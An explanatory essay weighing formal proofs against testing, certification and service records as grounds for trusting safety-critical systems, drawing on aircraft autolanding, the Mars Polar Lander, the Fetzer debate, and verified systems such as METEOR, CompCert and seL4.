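# Formal guarantees and empirical engineering assurance as grounds for trusting safety-critical autonomous systems

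## Two reasons to trust a machine with lives

A safety-critical system, such as an aircraft, car or medical device, is one whose failure could kill people, destroy property or damage the environment. Some now act with little or no human control, and some rely on neural networks, which are programs whose behavior comes from training examples rather than written rules. Engineers and regulators have two broad kinds of reason to trust such a machine. One is a formal guarantee, which is a mathematical proof that a model of the system meets a precise written statement of what it must do, given stated assumptions. The other is empirical. The machine has passed its tests, its makers followed a process that a regulator accepts, and earlier copies have run for years with few accidents. Researchers disagree about how much weight each kind deserves, especially for machines that learn.

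Both kinds of evidence exist for automatic landing, so we can use it to ask what would justify boarding an aircraft that lands itself. *Aircraft Autolander Safety Analysis Through Optimal Control-Based Reach Set Computation* (Bayen, Mitchell and colleagues, 2007) describes a typical approach, which begins about 10 nautical miles out. At about 5 miles the autopilot picks up the glide slope, a beam that marks a descent of roughly three degrees. The pilot extends the flaps in steps. At about 50 feet the aircraft leaves the beam and flares, flattening its descent so that it touches down gently.

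### What a proof covers

Bayen and colleagues worked out a proof for the landing of a simplified DC9-30, a twin-engine airliner. They treat the aircraft as a single point of mass $m$ with three changing quantities: speed $V$, flight-path angle $\gamma$ and altitude $z$. The controls are thrust $T$ and angle of attack $\alpha$, the angle at which the wing meets the air. With lift $L$, drag $D$ and gravity $g$, the motion follows

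$$\dot V = \frac{T\cos\alpha - D - mg\sin\gamma}{m}, \qquad \dot\gamma = \frac{T\sin\alpha + L - mg\cos\gamma}{mV}, \qquad \dot z = V\sin\gamma.$$

Next they define an envelope of acceptable states. The aircraft must stay safely above its stall speed and below a legal maximum, descend but not too steeply, and sink no faster at touchdown than the landing gear can bear. The computation then works backward from the states outside this envelope to find every state from which no permitted control input can keep the aircraft inside it. The remaining states are safe in the sense that some sequence of inputs will land the aircraft without taking it outside the envelope.

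With flaps and slats retracted, the safe set reaches only a few meters above the ground, so an aircraft any higher cannot land safely in that configuration. When the model allows a switch to 25 degrees of flap, the safe set extends to the top of the computed altitude range. Computing the safe set covers infinitely many starting states at once. Monte Carlo simulation, the usual alternative, runs a large number of sample landings and gives no information about the starting conditions in between.

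But the equations leave out wind, sideways motion and sensor error. Bayen and colleagues note that their proofs hold only within the limits of the model, and in 2007 computing power restricted such calculations to four or five variables. The proof shows that an aircraft obeying these equations could land safely from these states, but more of the same mathematics will not show whether the real aircraft obeys them closely enough.

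### What tests, certification and service add

Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, starts with how often a landing system will miss its touchdown limits. Its *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) limits touchdown to between 60 and 823 meters past the runway threshold, with the outer landing gear within 21 meters of the center line of a 45-meter-wide runway. The acceptable probability of breaking any one of these limits is one in a million when wind, weight and equipment tolerances vary as they would in service. When one of those variables is at its worst value, the acceptable probability rises to one in a hundred thousand, and the limit on how far down the runway the wheels may touch is slightly looser. For a wingtip or engine touching the ground before the wheels, the acceptable average probability is one in ten million.

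The manufacturer runs simulations rather than flying a million test landings, then flies enough real landings to check the simulator, typically about 100. So this approach also relies mostly on a model of the world, and EASA supplies acceptable models of wind, turbulence and wind shear. Simulation covers the model less thoroughly than a proof would, because it tests only a sample of the cases the model allows. The flight tests can reveal mistakes in the model because they use the real aircraft in real air. But the wind may never reach the intended limit during testing, in which case the applicant may ask EASA to accept four or more landings at 80 percent of that limit, with evidence that the system had margin to spare.

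Evidence of an aircraft's safety keeps growing after it enters service. Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems* (2018), estimates that all the aircraft of one airliner type fly about a billion hours in total, after perhaps 100,000 hours of testing. On the test record alone, 100,000 hours without failure give about an even chance of another 100,000, and a negligible chance of a billion. Some prior confidence that the aircraft has no faults therefore has to come from close scrutiny of its design and code. Given that confidence, flight tests can support the modest prediction that a small fleet will fly safely for six months. Its record over those months then supports a prediction for the next six, when more aircraft are flying. If something goes wrong, the authorities can ground the fleet and fix it, as they did with the Boeing 787. It is a little uncomfortable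 that passengers on the early flights have weaker evidence of safety than later passengers, whose evidence comes partly from those flights.

### The vocabulary

A *specification* is a precise statement of what a system must do or must never do. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, give two examples for an aircraft that a neural network lands from camera images. They write them in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, in which $\Diamond$ means "eventually" and $\Box$ means "always":

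$$\Diamond\,(\text{pitch} = 0 \wedge \text{altitude} = 0), \qquad \Box\,(\text{distance along runway} \le 3000\ \text{m}).$$

The aircraft must at some point be level and on the ground, and it must never pass the end of a 3,000-meter runway.

An *environment model* is the mathematical description of the world that a proof relies on. In Santa Cruz and Shoukry's model, an ideal pinhole camera whose pixels are either on or off is pointed at a runway made of two straight lines, with no fog or worn paint.

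*Verification* means showing that a system meets its specification. Goodloe's NASA paper, *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, gives the standard form for software: if condition $\psi$ holds at the start and the system $S$ runs, then $S$ finishes in a state where requirement $\phi$ holds. Engineers can verify by proof, by testing or by both. *Validation* means showing that the specification is the right one for the real use, and the first landing formula shows why this needs separate work. An aircraft that hits the ground with its fuselage level satisfies that formula, however fast it is descending. Santa Cruz and Shoukry offer the formula only as an illustration, and a fuller specification would limit the force of the touchdown, as EASA's rule does. But a proof takes its specification as given, so even a flawless proof of the formula would not correct the omission.

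*Assurance* is all the evidence and argument that justifies confidence in a system's safety. A *safety case* arranges that material into a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Certification* is a regulator's formal acceptance that the product meets the required standards. A *failure rate* is the expected number of failures per hour, per mile or per demand. EASA's one in a million is a rate per landing, which counts as one demand, while Rushby's calculation uses hours.

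### Reliable and unsafe

In *Engineering a Safer World*, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argues that a low failure rate does not make a system safe. She defines reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. A component can meet its requirements exactly and still cause an accident.

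Her example is another automatic landing, that of the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA launched in January 1999. Leveson gives the details in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*. Each of the three landing legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown, and the software had to cut the engines within 50 milliseconds of it, or the craft might tip over. The sensors also produced a brief false signal when the legs unfolded during descent. Engineers knew this, but the software requirements did not mention it. The software probably took the false signals for a landing and shut down the engines at a height of 40 meters, and the craft fell and hit the ground at 22 meters per second. Because the lander was lost, this is only the most likely scenario, but in it neither the legs nor the software malfunctioned.

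A proof that the code met its detailed requirements would have succeeded, and tests written from the same requirements would have passed. A more general requirement was to guard against premature touchdown signals. An attempt to prove that the code met this requirement, using a sensor model that included the unfolding of the legs, would have failed and exposed the fault. The problem was in what people had written down about the sensors, and either method could have caught it only if someone had included how the sensors behaved when the legs unfolded.

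The reverse case, safe but unreliable, is familiar in aviation. For landing systems in which the pilot follows guidance on a head-up display, EASA accepts a simulator demonstration of 80 approaches in limiting winds if no more than 20 percent end in a go-around, where the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away. A system that fails to complete one landing in five is unreliable at landing, but it can still be safe because going around is safe.

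### Why learned components are hard to specify

A camera-based landing system replaces or supplements the radio beam with a neural network that processes images of the runway. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) studied a prototype that guides an aircraft down from 2,300 meters away. Their main difficulty was that the perception component had no specification.

Goodloe explains that in conventional software, engineers refine a requirement until it is exact enough to program and to check. A network that classifies pictures of birds may have gigabytes of examples, but nobody can write down what makes an image a picture of a cardinal. "Pedestrian" is just as hard to define. A car's designers can easily write "do not hit pedestrians", but the perception software needs the word defined over pixel values, for people in costumes, people half hidden behind vans, and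 people wheeling bicycles across the road, like the woman an Uber test car killed in March 2018. Without that definition, engineers cannot state exactly what a proof should establish. Testers are only slightly better off, because they can compare the network's answers with human labels on a set of held-out pictures but then have to argue statistically about all the others.

That argument is harder than it would be for ordinary code, because a network's behavior between tested inputs is hard to predict. A change to an image too small for a person to notice can change the network's answer. For conventional flight software, engineers measure how thoroughly their tests exercise the branches in the program. A network has little branching of this kind, and tests that activate every neuron are, in Goodloe's judgment, easy to construct and not very meaningful. Researchers do have an exact specification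 for stability under small changes. A network $N$ is locally robust at an input $x_0$ if

$$\forall x.\ \|x - x_0\| \le \delta \Rightarrow N(x) = N(x_0),$$

so that no change smaller than $\delta$ alters the answer. Researchers have put a great deal of effort into verifying this property, partly because they have so few others to verify. It does not require the answer to be correct, though. A network that steadily labels a pedestrian as a lamppost is locally robust.

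Retraining adds a further difficulty because it can alter every parameter in a network at once. A proof about the old version need not hold for the new one, and the old version's years of good service may not be evidence that the new one is safe. In civil aviation, engineers repeat the safety analysis whenever the system changes. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organized at the University of Pennsylvania, finds the same problem with retraining in medicine, where clinical trials and statistical validation are the established methods. Developers want to retrain models as new patient data arrive, but they still lack the statistical tools to do so without relaxing the standard of evaluation.

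The difficulty varies. Some learned components, such as ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions, take over jobs that engineers already know how to specify. A rule for the whole machine can also sometimes be checked even when a rule for one part cannot. For example, a simple program can confirm in flight that an aircraft has stayed inside a permitted area, but it cannot confirm that a classifier has correctly identified a Persian cat.

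Li and colleagues combine measurement with proof. They measure the range of error in the network's estimate of the aircraft's position, then prove that the rest of the system lands safely as long as the error stays within that range. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares this to driving with a speedometer that is never wrong by more than 5 miles per hour, where staying 5 below the limit ensures that you don't speed. Because the range comes from sampled images, the guarantee is partly statistical, and it covers only the conditions for which they could establish a workable range. They found that the guarantee might fail when the sun is low on the horizon.

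### Necessary, sufficient, useful

Arguments about proof often run together three claims that need different evidence.

Proof is *necessary* if no machine can be safe without it or, more plausibly, if nobody can have good reason to call a machine safe without it. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro defend this claim for advanced AI, but Tony Hoare, a pioneer of program proof, conceded in 1996 that much software had become reliable without it. The safety record of airliners is the obvious counterexample. Rushby calculates that testing alone cannot support confidence over a billion hours, but this does not make proof necessary, because he fills the gap with scrutiny of the whole development process, which may or may not include proof.

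Proof is *sufficient* if a system that has one needs no other evidence. Hardly anyone openly defends this view, and Bayen and colleagues reject it for their own result, which they say holds only within the limits of their model. Cases like the Mars Polar Lander should worry anyone tempted to treat proof as sufficient.

Proof is *useful* if it adds to the other evidence. Goodloe argues that it does in conventional avionics, where developers increasingly use formal tools alongside testing to earn credit toward certification. How useful it is depends on what causes accidents. If landing accidents came mainly from combinations of speed and descent angle that nobody had thought to simulate, a proof like the one for the DC9-30 could remove much of the risk. If they came mainly from gusts or false sensor signals, which that proof's equations omit, it would remove very little, and another hundred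 test landings might be more worthwhile.

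## What a proof of safety establishes

The DC9-30 proof applies only to an aircraft that obeys its equations. Every formal guarantee is conditional in this way. Write $E$ for the environment model, $A$ for whatever else the proof assumes, such as working brakes, and $S$ for the specification. The theorem is then

$$(E \wedge A) \Rightarrow S.$$

In words, if the world behaves as the model describes and the other assumptions hold, the system meets its specification. The proof does not show that $E$ or $A$ is true. If either is false, the theorem is still true, just as "if it rains, the match is off" is still true on a dry day, but we can't use it to conclude anything about $S$.

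### A car and a wall

Suppose a car is $p$ meters from a wall and driving straight at it at $v$ meters per second. Its brakes can reduce its speed by at most $a$ meters per second each second. When can it still avoid the wall?

Under full braking, the speed after $t$ seconds is $v - at$, so the car stops after $v/a$ seconds. By then it has traveled

$$v\cdot\frac{v}{a} - \frac{1}{2}a\left(\frac{v}{a}\right)^2 = \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

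Gentler braking would only carry it further. If $p$ is smaller than this distance, no controller can save the car, however clever it is. If $p$ is at least this large, full braking will. So the car can stay safe only if

$$p \ge \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, uses the same calculation to warn roboticists against the common mistake of counting every position short of the wall as safe. A car one meter from the wall and moving toward it at 20 m/s is certain to hit it. As in the DC9-30 proof, the safe set is smaller, and here it contains only the states from which the car can still stop.

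The proof also has to show that the car never leaves that set. The spare distance is $q = p - v^2/(2a)$. During full braking, $p$ and $v^2/(2a)$ both shrink at the rate $v$, so $q$ stays constant. If $q$ starts at zero or above, it stays there, and the car stops before it passes the wall. A property that holds at the start and that every step preserves, like $q \ge 0$, is an *invariant*. Finding a suitable one is often the hard part of a safety proof.

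On a dry road, with $v = 20$ m/s and $a = 8$ m/s², the car needs 25 meters to stop. On ice, where $a$ might be 2 m/s², it needs 100. A driver who trusts the dry-road figure and brakes 25 meters from the wall on ice will hit it at about 17 m/s. The proof is still valid, but it no longer applies to this car because it assumed braking of 8 m/s².

### How engineers obtain proofs

With *theorem proving*, a person writes the system and its specification in a formal logic and supplies the key ideas, such as the invariant above. A program then checks every step of the proof. The reasoning is symbolic, so one proof covers every speed, every distance and every positive value of $a$, but producing it takes a lot of work.

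*Model checking* is more automatic. Software explores every state that a finite model can reach. For the traffic lights at a junction, it would check every combination of light colors and sensor readings for one in which both roads have a green light. If it finds one, it reports the sequence of events that led there, which helps with debugging. But the number of states multiplies with each added component, and someone has to simplify continuous quantities such as speed before the search can begin.

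*Abstract interpretation* analyzes a program's code using ranges in place of exact values. Suppose a line of code computes $v^2/(2a)$, with $v$ between 0 and 40 and $a$ between 2 and 8. The result must lie between 0 and 400, and the divisor between 4 and 16, so the line never divides by zero on any permitted input. If the analyzer can establish only that $a$ lies between 0 and 8, it raises an alarm, even if $a$ is never zero in use. A sound analyzer may raise false alarms, but it does not miss errors of the kind it checks for. Engineers mostly use the method to rule out general faults like division by zero, which does not prove that a car will never hit a wall.

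All of these methods prove conditional statements, which can be true but useless. Kim describes a theorem that assumes a controller exists that keeps the robot safe, then concludes that the robot is safe under that controller. He says this theorem often appears in less obvious forms in work on robot safety. In these versions, researchers choose a plausible mathematical test for safety but never check whether the motors are strong enough for the robot to pass it. Some then demonstrate the method on a simplified model of a robot that can change its velocity instantly. Such a robot can avoid any stationary obstacle by stopping, so the demonstration is no evidence that the method works on machines with momentum.

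A specification can be just as empty. Ladkin (2019) points out in *Fetzer*, a post to a system safety mailing list, that every program meets a specification logically equivalent to "true", and the proof takes one step. We therefore can't judge a proof of safety without reading both its assumptions and its conclusion.

### From the theorem to the world

Even a substantial theorem can fail to protect people because of flaws in its specification, its model of the environment or the machine that runs the code.

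**Specification and intention.** *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) gives an example in which a programmer wants to split a number $C$ into two factors and writes the specification "produce $A$ and $B$ such that $A \times B = C$". A program proved to meet this specification returns 1 and 14 when given 14. The programmer adds that neither factor may be 1, and a new program, also proved correct, returns −1 and −14. Both proofs are sound, but each time the programmer left a requirement out of the specification because it seemed too obvious to mention.

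Smith doubts that anyone can write down every requirement of this sort. A buyer who orders a refrigerator by specification will remember the temperature and the price, but probably won't think to add that it shouldn't throw objects when the door opens. Similarly, our car could meet the specification "never hit the wall" by stopping in the fast lane of a highway.

Adjusting the specification during verification creates a further difficulty. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argue in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that checking a program against a specification has value only if people derived the two independently. In real projects, when a check fails, engineers change one to fit the other. They have good reason to do so, but after enough changes both can contain the same misunderstanding.

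**Model and environment.** On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack after its radar signals reflected off the rising moon. Smith argues that a formal specification and proof would probably not have exposed the problem, because the designers would have based both on a model that did not include the moon.

A model stands between a program and the world. Mathematical logic has a precise theory of how programs relate to models, but there is no comparable theory of how models relate to the world. Simulation has the same problem because a simulator is itself a model, which is why EASA also asks for real landings.

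The model can also include more of the world outside the program, however. In *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, a draft reply to critics of the field, McCarthy (1989) imagines a program that clears aircraft to land. One specification covers only the program's inputs, outputs and internal records: do not clear an aircraft until the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets it is a purely mathematical question. A broader specification is that the aircraft land safely. To prove that, we would have to assume that the sensors locate the aircraft correctly, the radio works, the pilots obey, the aircraft function properly, and nobody is flying around outside the system. Given a mathematical theory of all this, a proof is possible, and McCarthy thinks it useful to prove that the narrow specification implies the broad one. This result would be more interesting than a proof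 of the narrow specification alone, but it would depend on more assumptions that could be false.

**Proved code and running machine.** A proof about a program's text does not by itself establish what the computer will do. McCarthy notes that the machine may break, its manual may describe it wrongly, and there may be faults in the compiler that translates the program into machine instructions or in the software that checked the proof. Engineers call the parts they rely on without proof the *trusted base*. Hardware failure is a real danger. Smith mentions a faulty chip that inserted random digits into an early-warning system's count of Soviet missiles. But McCarthy remarks that we would be much better off if hardware failure were the usual reason programs fail.

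Testing can find problems in all of these places. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, asked Gerwin Klein how his colleagues test seL4, an operating system kernel whose functions have all been proved correct. They still test the code that the proof assumes to be correct, the unverified configurations, the timing, and how the kernel works with other software. They also test verified code to confirm that its interface is what they intended, which a proof against the written specification cannot establish.

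### Proofs that nobody reads

Computer scientists have argued over these weaknesses since the 1970s, and some of their arguments went further than the points above. De Millo and colleagues predicted that program verification was "bound to fail". They based this on a view of mathematics in which a proof on paper does little to make mathematicians believe a theorem. In their view, belief comes later, as colleagues listen to the proof, referees read it, and other people restate it, generalize it and use it in their own work. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-color conjecture stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. In the 1970s, an American and a Japanese group published contradictory results about the same topological object. They exchanged proofs, and neither could find the other's error. The Japanese group reconsidered only after a third team's proof supported the American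 result.

Proofs about programs get no such treatment, because they are long and shallow and nobody wants to read them. De Millo and colleagues imagine a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED". The programmer knows the program is formally correct, but not within what limits it will work or what happens outside them. De Millo and colleagues also feared what they called the Titanic effect, in which belief in a proof leads designers to remove safeguards, so that any failure is massive. Their evidence was a note by the designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, who had not specially provided for run-time errors because they expected every program to be verified.

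McCarthy's answer to the complaint that people won't read these proofs is that nobody ever planned to. Researchers knew from the start that the proofs would be too long and dull to check by hand, and meant computers to check them. We then have to trust the checker, but it is a single program, and if many people rely on it, it can justify a great deal of human scrutiny. That seems right to me for the deductive steps. In effect, relying on a checker moves the social process from thousands of unreadable proofs to one piece of software that specialists have good reason to argue about.

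The prediction that verification would never reach real software also turned out to be wrong. De Millo and colleagues complained in 1979 that nobody had verified even one working system. *Program Verification*, an early survey of automated provers, reports machine-checked proofs for a compiler of about 3,000 lines and a computer-network interface of more than 4,200. Both were real programs, though small by commercial standards.

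The other half of the 1979 argument, that a machine cannot check the informal step from what people want to a formal specification, has held up better. People have to read the specification and the assumptions and argue about them. If these are as long as the program, that may be nearly as hopeless as reading the proof. De Millo and colleagues give the example of the French national railroad's payroll, which had more than 3,000 pay rates. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, in a note on his *Letter to the Editor* about the paper, says it contains some excellent observations but draws the wrong conclusions. His main objection is that it set sensible engineers who ignore verification against the most naive enthusiasts for it, though he admits there were quite a few such enthusiasts.

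### Whether anyone can prove a machine correct

The philosopher James Fetzer raises a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argues that the idea of program verification confuses algorithms with programs. An algorithm is a logical structure, so we can prove things about it. A program, as he uses the word, is a causal model of that structure that makes a physical machine behave in a certain way. We learn what physical things do by observing them, and deduction cannot establish how they will behave. He concludes that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing how programs perform is impossible even in theory.

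Ardis, Basili and eight colleagues (1989) answered with an angry letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, accusing Fetzer of attacking a straw man. They said verification researchers had never promised an absolute guarantee about what happens on the hardware and had carefully described the limits of their proofs. One of the ten, Nancy Leveson, does not believe that correct software is enough to make a system safe. Fetzer replied in the same issue that Hoare and his fellow pioneer Edsger Dijkstra had in effect made such claims. He denied having called verification useless, and said his point was that people should not pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but cannot apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which can apply to them but is not conclusive.

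Once he had put it that way, little disagreement remained. Both sides accepted that proofs about physical machines depend on premises that only experience can support. They differed over whether anyone had said otherwise, and the record is mixed. Paulson thinks that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to give up testing altogether. Yet McCarthy describes the goal of verification as eliminating the testing of programs on individual cases, in the same draft that lists many ways for a verified program to fail. The historian of computing Edgar Daylight also found later researchers writing that whatever they prove about a program "will actually hold when the program runs". Daylight restates Fetzer's point more exactly, saying that these researchers have proved a property of a mathematical model of the program.

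I think Fetzer was right about the logic, but his argument gives us no particular reason to distrust proofs about computers. If it showed that such proofs were pointless, it would show the same about most of physics. Newton proved theorems about idealized planets, and engineers used his laws to land people on the moon. Yet we have no deductive proof that real planets will go on obeying the equations, and as Paulson says, Newton's laws fail for electrons and black holes. McCarthy likewise regards verification as a branch of applied mathematics, with whatever philosophical problems the other branches have. Fetzer's argument does give us a reason to ask how good the evidence is for each premise of a proof. We have seen computer chips add correctly an enormous number of times, but we have much weaker grounds for assuming that pilots will always obey the control tower.

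Proof is useful even though we still have to observe the world, partly because tests of software are a poor guide to untested cases. After a short drive, an experienced motorist can predict fairly well how a car will handle a steep hill or a dirt road. A computer system is less predictable, and Paulson compares it to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. A proof covers any number of leaves, provided that the model includes leaves.

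Smith gives another reason, although he thinks calling these results proofs of correctness is "somewhere between misleading and immoral" and would prefer "relative consistency". To construct a proof, people have to write down, explicitly and in full, the model on which both the program and the specification depend. Many bugs come from vagueness about that model, and they tend to surface during the attempt, before any proof is finished. In our example, someone has to write "$a = 8$", and a colleague who has driven in winter can then object to it.

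### Provable safety modulo assumptions

A more recent proposal is to reflect this lesson in the name by replacing "provable safety" with "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" is mathematicians' slang for "apart from". It arose in an argument about driverless cars, in which critics objected that a claimed proof of safety relied on assumptions about slippery roads and unpredictable pedestrians. Researchers would list their assumptions openly and measure progress by how far they could reduce them.

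We could weaken the assumption that the car's brakes deliver 8 m/s² and assume only that they deliver at least 2 m/s². The same proof would then cover both dry roads and ice. Specialists call this kind of model a sound overapproximation because it includes everything the real system might do, and probably some things it won't. The model doesn't have to be exact, but it restricts the car even on dry roads. At 20 m/s the car must now keep 100 meters clear, and with only 25 meters of clear road it may go no faster than 10 m/s.

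Engineers can also extend a proof to cover something they previously had to assume. If they verify the compiler, its correctness moves out of $A$ and becomes a theorem, though that theorem will have its own assumptions about the processor. If the car measured the grip of the road as it drove, we would no longer have to assume anything about the weather, but we would have to assume something about the accuracy of the sensor.

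Counting assumptions would be a bad way to measure progress, because a dozen about computer arithmetic may matter less than one about ice. Probability is a better measure. If the theorem is correct, the system can violate its specification only when some premise is false, so

$$P(\text{not } S) \le P(\text{not } E \text{ or not } A).$$

Suppose the road is more slippery than we assumed on one trip in a thousand, and every other premise always holds. The proof then shows that the car crashes into a wall on at most one trip in a thousand. The true rate may be far lower, since most of those trips don't involve a wall, but the proof doesn't show that. To support a figure like EASA's one in a million from the proof alone, we would need to know that its premises are false on at most one trip in a million, and we can only learn that from evidence about roads, brakes and sensors.

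## Formally verified systems in use

Engineers have proved some conventional software correct and then put it into service or given it to people who tried to break it. The results are the evidence for how often the premises of real safety proofs turn out to be false. There are few such systems, but enough to show where problems tend to start.

### Driverless trains in Paris

Line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in October 1998 without drivers. The supplier, Matra Transport, wrote the safety-critical part of its control system, METEOR, using the B method. Engineers who use B begin with an abstract mathematical description of what the software must do, then add detail in steps until they can translate it into code. At each step a tool generates *proof obligations*, statements that must all be true for the detailed version to satisfy the abstract one.

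RATP, the city's transport operator, insisted on B because testing had proved inadequate before. Bonvoisin (2016), in *25 years of formal methods at RATP*, describes SACEM, an earlier train control system for line A, which behaved unsafely in site trials after finishing its validation. A group of experts modeled the code mathematically, without a proof tool, and found safety bugs that the test campaigns had missed. Bonvoisin (2017), in slides of the same title, counts about 20 unsafe scenarios, which engineers corrected before the system entered service in 1989. Testing deserves some of the credit, since the site trials had revealed the unsafe behavior.

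For METEOR, the engineers wrote about 110,000 lines of B, which they translated into 86,000 lines of the programming language Ada. (Bonvoisin's slides give 150,000 lines of Ada, without explaining the difference.) *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a 2014 post to a system safety mailing list, lists 27,800 proof obligations. Software proved nearly 92 percent of them, and people spent 7.1 person-months proving the other 2,250 or so, not counting the time spent writing the models.

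Nobody reported a bug in the proved software after that, during validation, on-site tests or the years of service that followed. In 2016 Bonvoisin wrote that it had never needed modification. By then the line had been extended in 2003, 2007 and 2010, according to Siemens Mobility's *Renewal and extension of Line 14 in Paris*. The record ended in February 2024, when a new automation system carried its first passengers. Rail Technology Magazine's *Construction work on Line 14* describes METEOR as the less advanced of the two, so it seems to have been replaced because of its age rather than any fault.

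RATP paid for the development of the B tools and has promoted the method ever since, so it isn't a neutral source. Its later projects are more informative because they allow proof to be compared with the suppliers' validation on the same software. European procurement rules prevented RATP from requiring every supplier to use B, and some suppliers used methods without proof. From 2010 RATP therefore took finished software, translated it into a formal model and tried to prove the safety requirements itself. Bonvoisin reports that every time it did this, it found unsafe bugs that the suppliers' validation had missed, though he doesn't say how many.

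Trains also suit this approach unusually well because they move along a fixed track that one organization controls, so the environment model can be simple and fairly accurate. METEOR's designers addressed part of the trusted base by running the software on a processor that encodes its data to detect its own errors. RATP uses separate tools to check the configuration data, which describe the particular line. Even so, in 2016 Bonvoisin considered only the software nearly mastered. He thought RATP was still far from proving that the requirements for all the equipment, taken together, make the railway safe.

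### A compiler under random testing

Outsiders have run such an experiment on compilers, though no comparable one exists for trains. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. The researchers compiled each one with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and a majority vote usually showed which. This method requires every random program to have exactly one correct meaning, so most of Csmith's complexity went into avoiding the many constructions that the C standard leaves undefined.

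"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing in which researchers reported more than 325 bugs to 11 compiler teams. Every compiler they tested, including some routinely used for safety-critical equipment, crashed on some valid programs and silently translated others into wrong code.

One of the 11 was CompCert, a compiler whose developers had proved that its translation preserves the meaning of the original program. In one test, a function compared −1 with a number that could only be 0 or 1, and CompCert's code returned false when the correct result was true. This bug and five like it were in the compiler's unverified front end. Two others came from the model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced an instruction to reserve 44,432 bytes of memory, which is too large for the instruction's signed 16-bit field. The model did not include that limit. The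 assembler, which runs next, rejected the instruction, so the mistake did no harm.

Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code bugs in the part of CompCert that rearranges code to make it faster, but they found such bugs in the same part of every other compiler they tested. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the front end, and the version under development in early 2011 produced no wrong code in testing that used about six years of processor time. The result doesn't cover recursion, text strings or floating-point numbers, because Csmith, which generated the test programs, didn't use them. This is still some of the best evidence for the value of proof, because all the compilers faced the same kind of test and the difference appeared in the part that CompCert's developers had proved correct.

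### A kernel and a flight-control program

Yang and colleagues point out that a faulty compiler could undermine other verification projects, and they name seL4 and Airbus's fly-by-wire software.

The seL4 operating system kernel controls which programs may use which parts of the computer. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof that its 8,700 lines of C meet their specification. Designing and writing the kernel had taken about two person-years. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including time spent developing tools that other projects could reuse. It assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a few hundred lines of assembly code were correct, though the team later found a way to check the compiled program as well.

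DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested this kind of software against attackers in its HACMS program, which began in 2012. Engineers rebuilt parts of the software on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. On the helicopter, a red team, specialists DARPA had engaged to break in, started with control of the section of the computer that handled the camera. They could not get from there into the rest of the system. This was only a test, and another team with more time might have succeeded. But the proof gives a reason to expect that others would fail too, at least by the routes of attack its model includes. The result is not evidence that the flight software flies the helicopter well, because the kernel's job is to keep programs apart.

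The Spectre attacks, disclosed in January 2018, extract secrets from a processor by measuring how long operations take. seL4's proofs did not model timing at that level, so they could not rule out such leaks.

Airbus has used proof for a more limited purpose. In 2003 Astrée, an abstract interpretation tool from the École normale supérieure in Paris, analyzed the primary flight-control software of the A340, about 132,000 lines of C. It proved, in under two hours and without human help, that run-time errors such as division by zero could not occur in the program. Airbus later replaced some tests of individual program units with proofs, which aviation's certification standard allows. The aircraft's good record doesn't show how much the proofs contributed, because Airbus also tested and certified the software in the usual ways.

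### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet (34,000 lines), Verdi (54,000) and Chapar (20,000). A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several computers, and the copies must stay consistent even when messages go missing or a machine crashes. The protocols for this are notoriously hard to program correctly. Fonseca and colleagues found the bugs by reading the code and testing it with duplicated packets and failing disks.

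Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, the code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk. Verdi saved a snapshot of its data every 1,000 events, but it deleted the old snapshot before safely writing the new one, so a crash at the wrong moment lost the data. It also failed to treat line breaks inside a client's request as ordinary text, which let a client put several commands in one request. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated by a method that can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicated packet could overwrite a newer value with an old one. Nine of the eleven bugs made servers crash or hang, although these systems are meant to keep running when machines fail.

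Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's program correctly ignored duplicate requests, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the feature off, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers said they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness did not include the feature. The omission might still have mattered to anyone using the system for bank transfers. In a sample application for Chapar, a check that should have caught inconsistent data could never fail because its condition was always true.

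The last three bugs were in the verification tools. IronFleet came with a prover built for 64-bit computers and supporting libraries built for 32-bit ones, so the prover crashed on startup. Another tool misread the resulting output and reported success, so any program would pass verification, even one containing an obvious contradiction. Interrupting the verifier from the keyboard also produced a report that it had found no errors.

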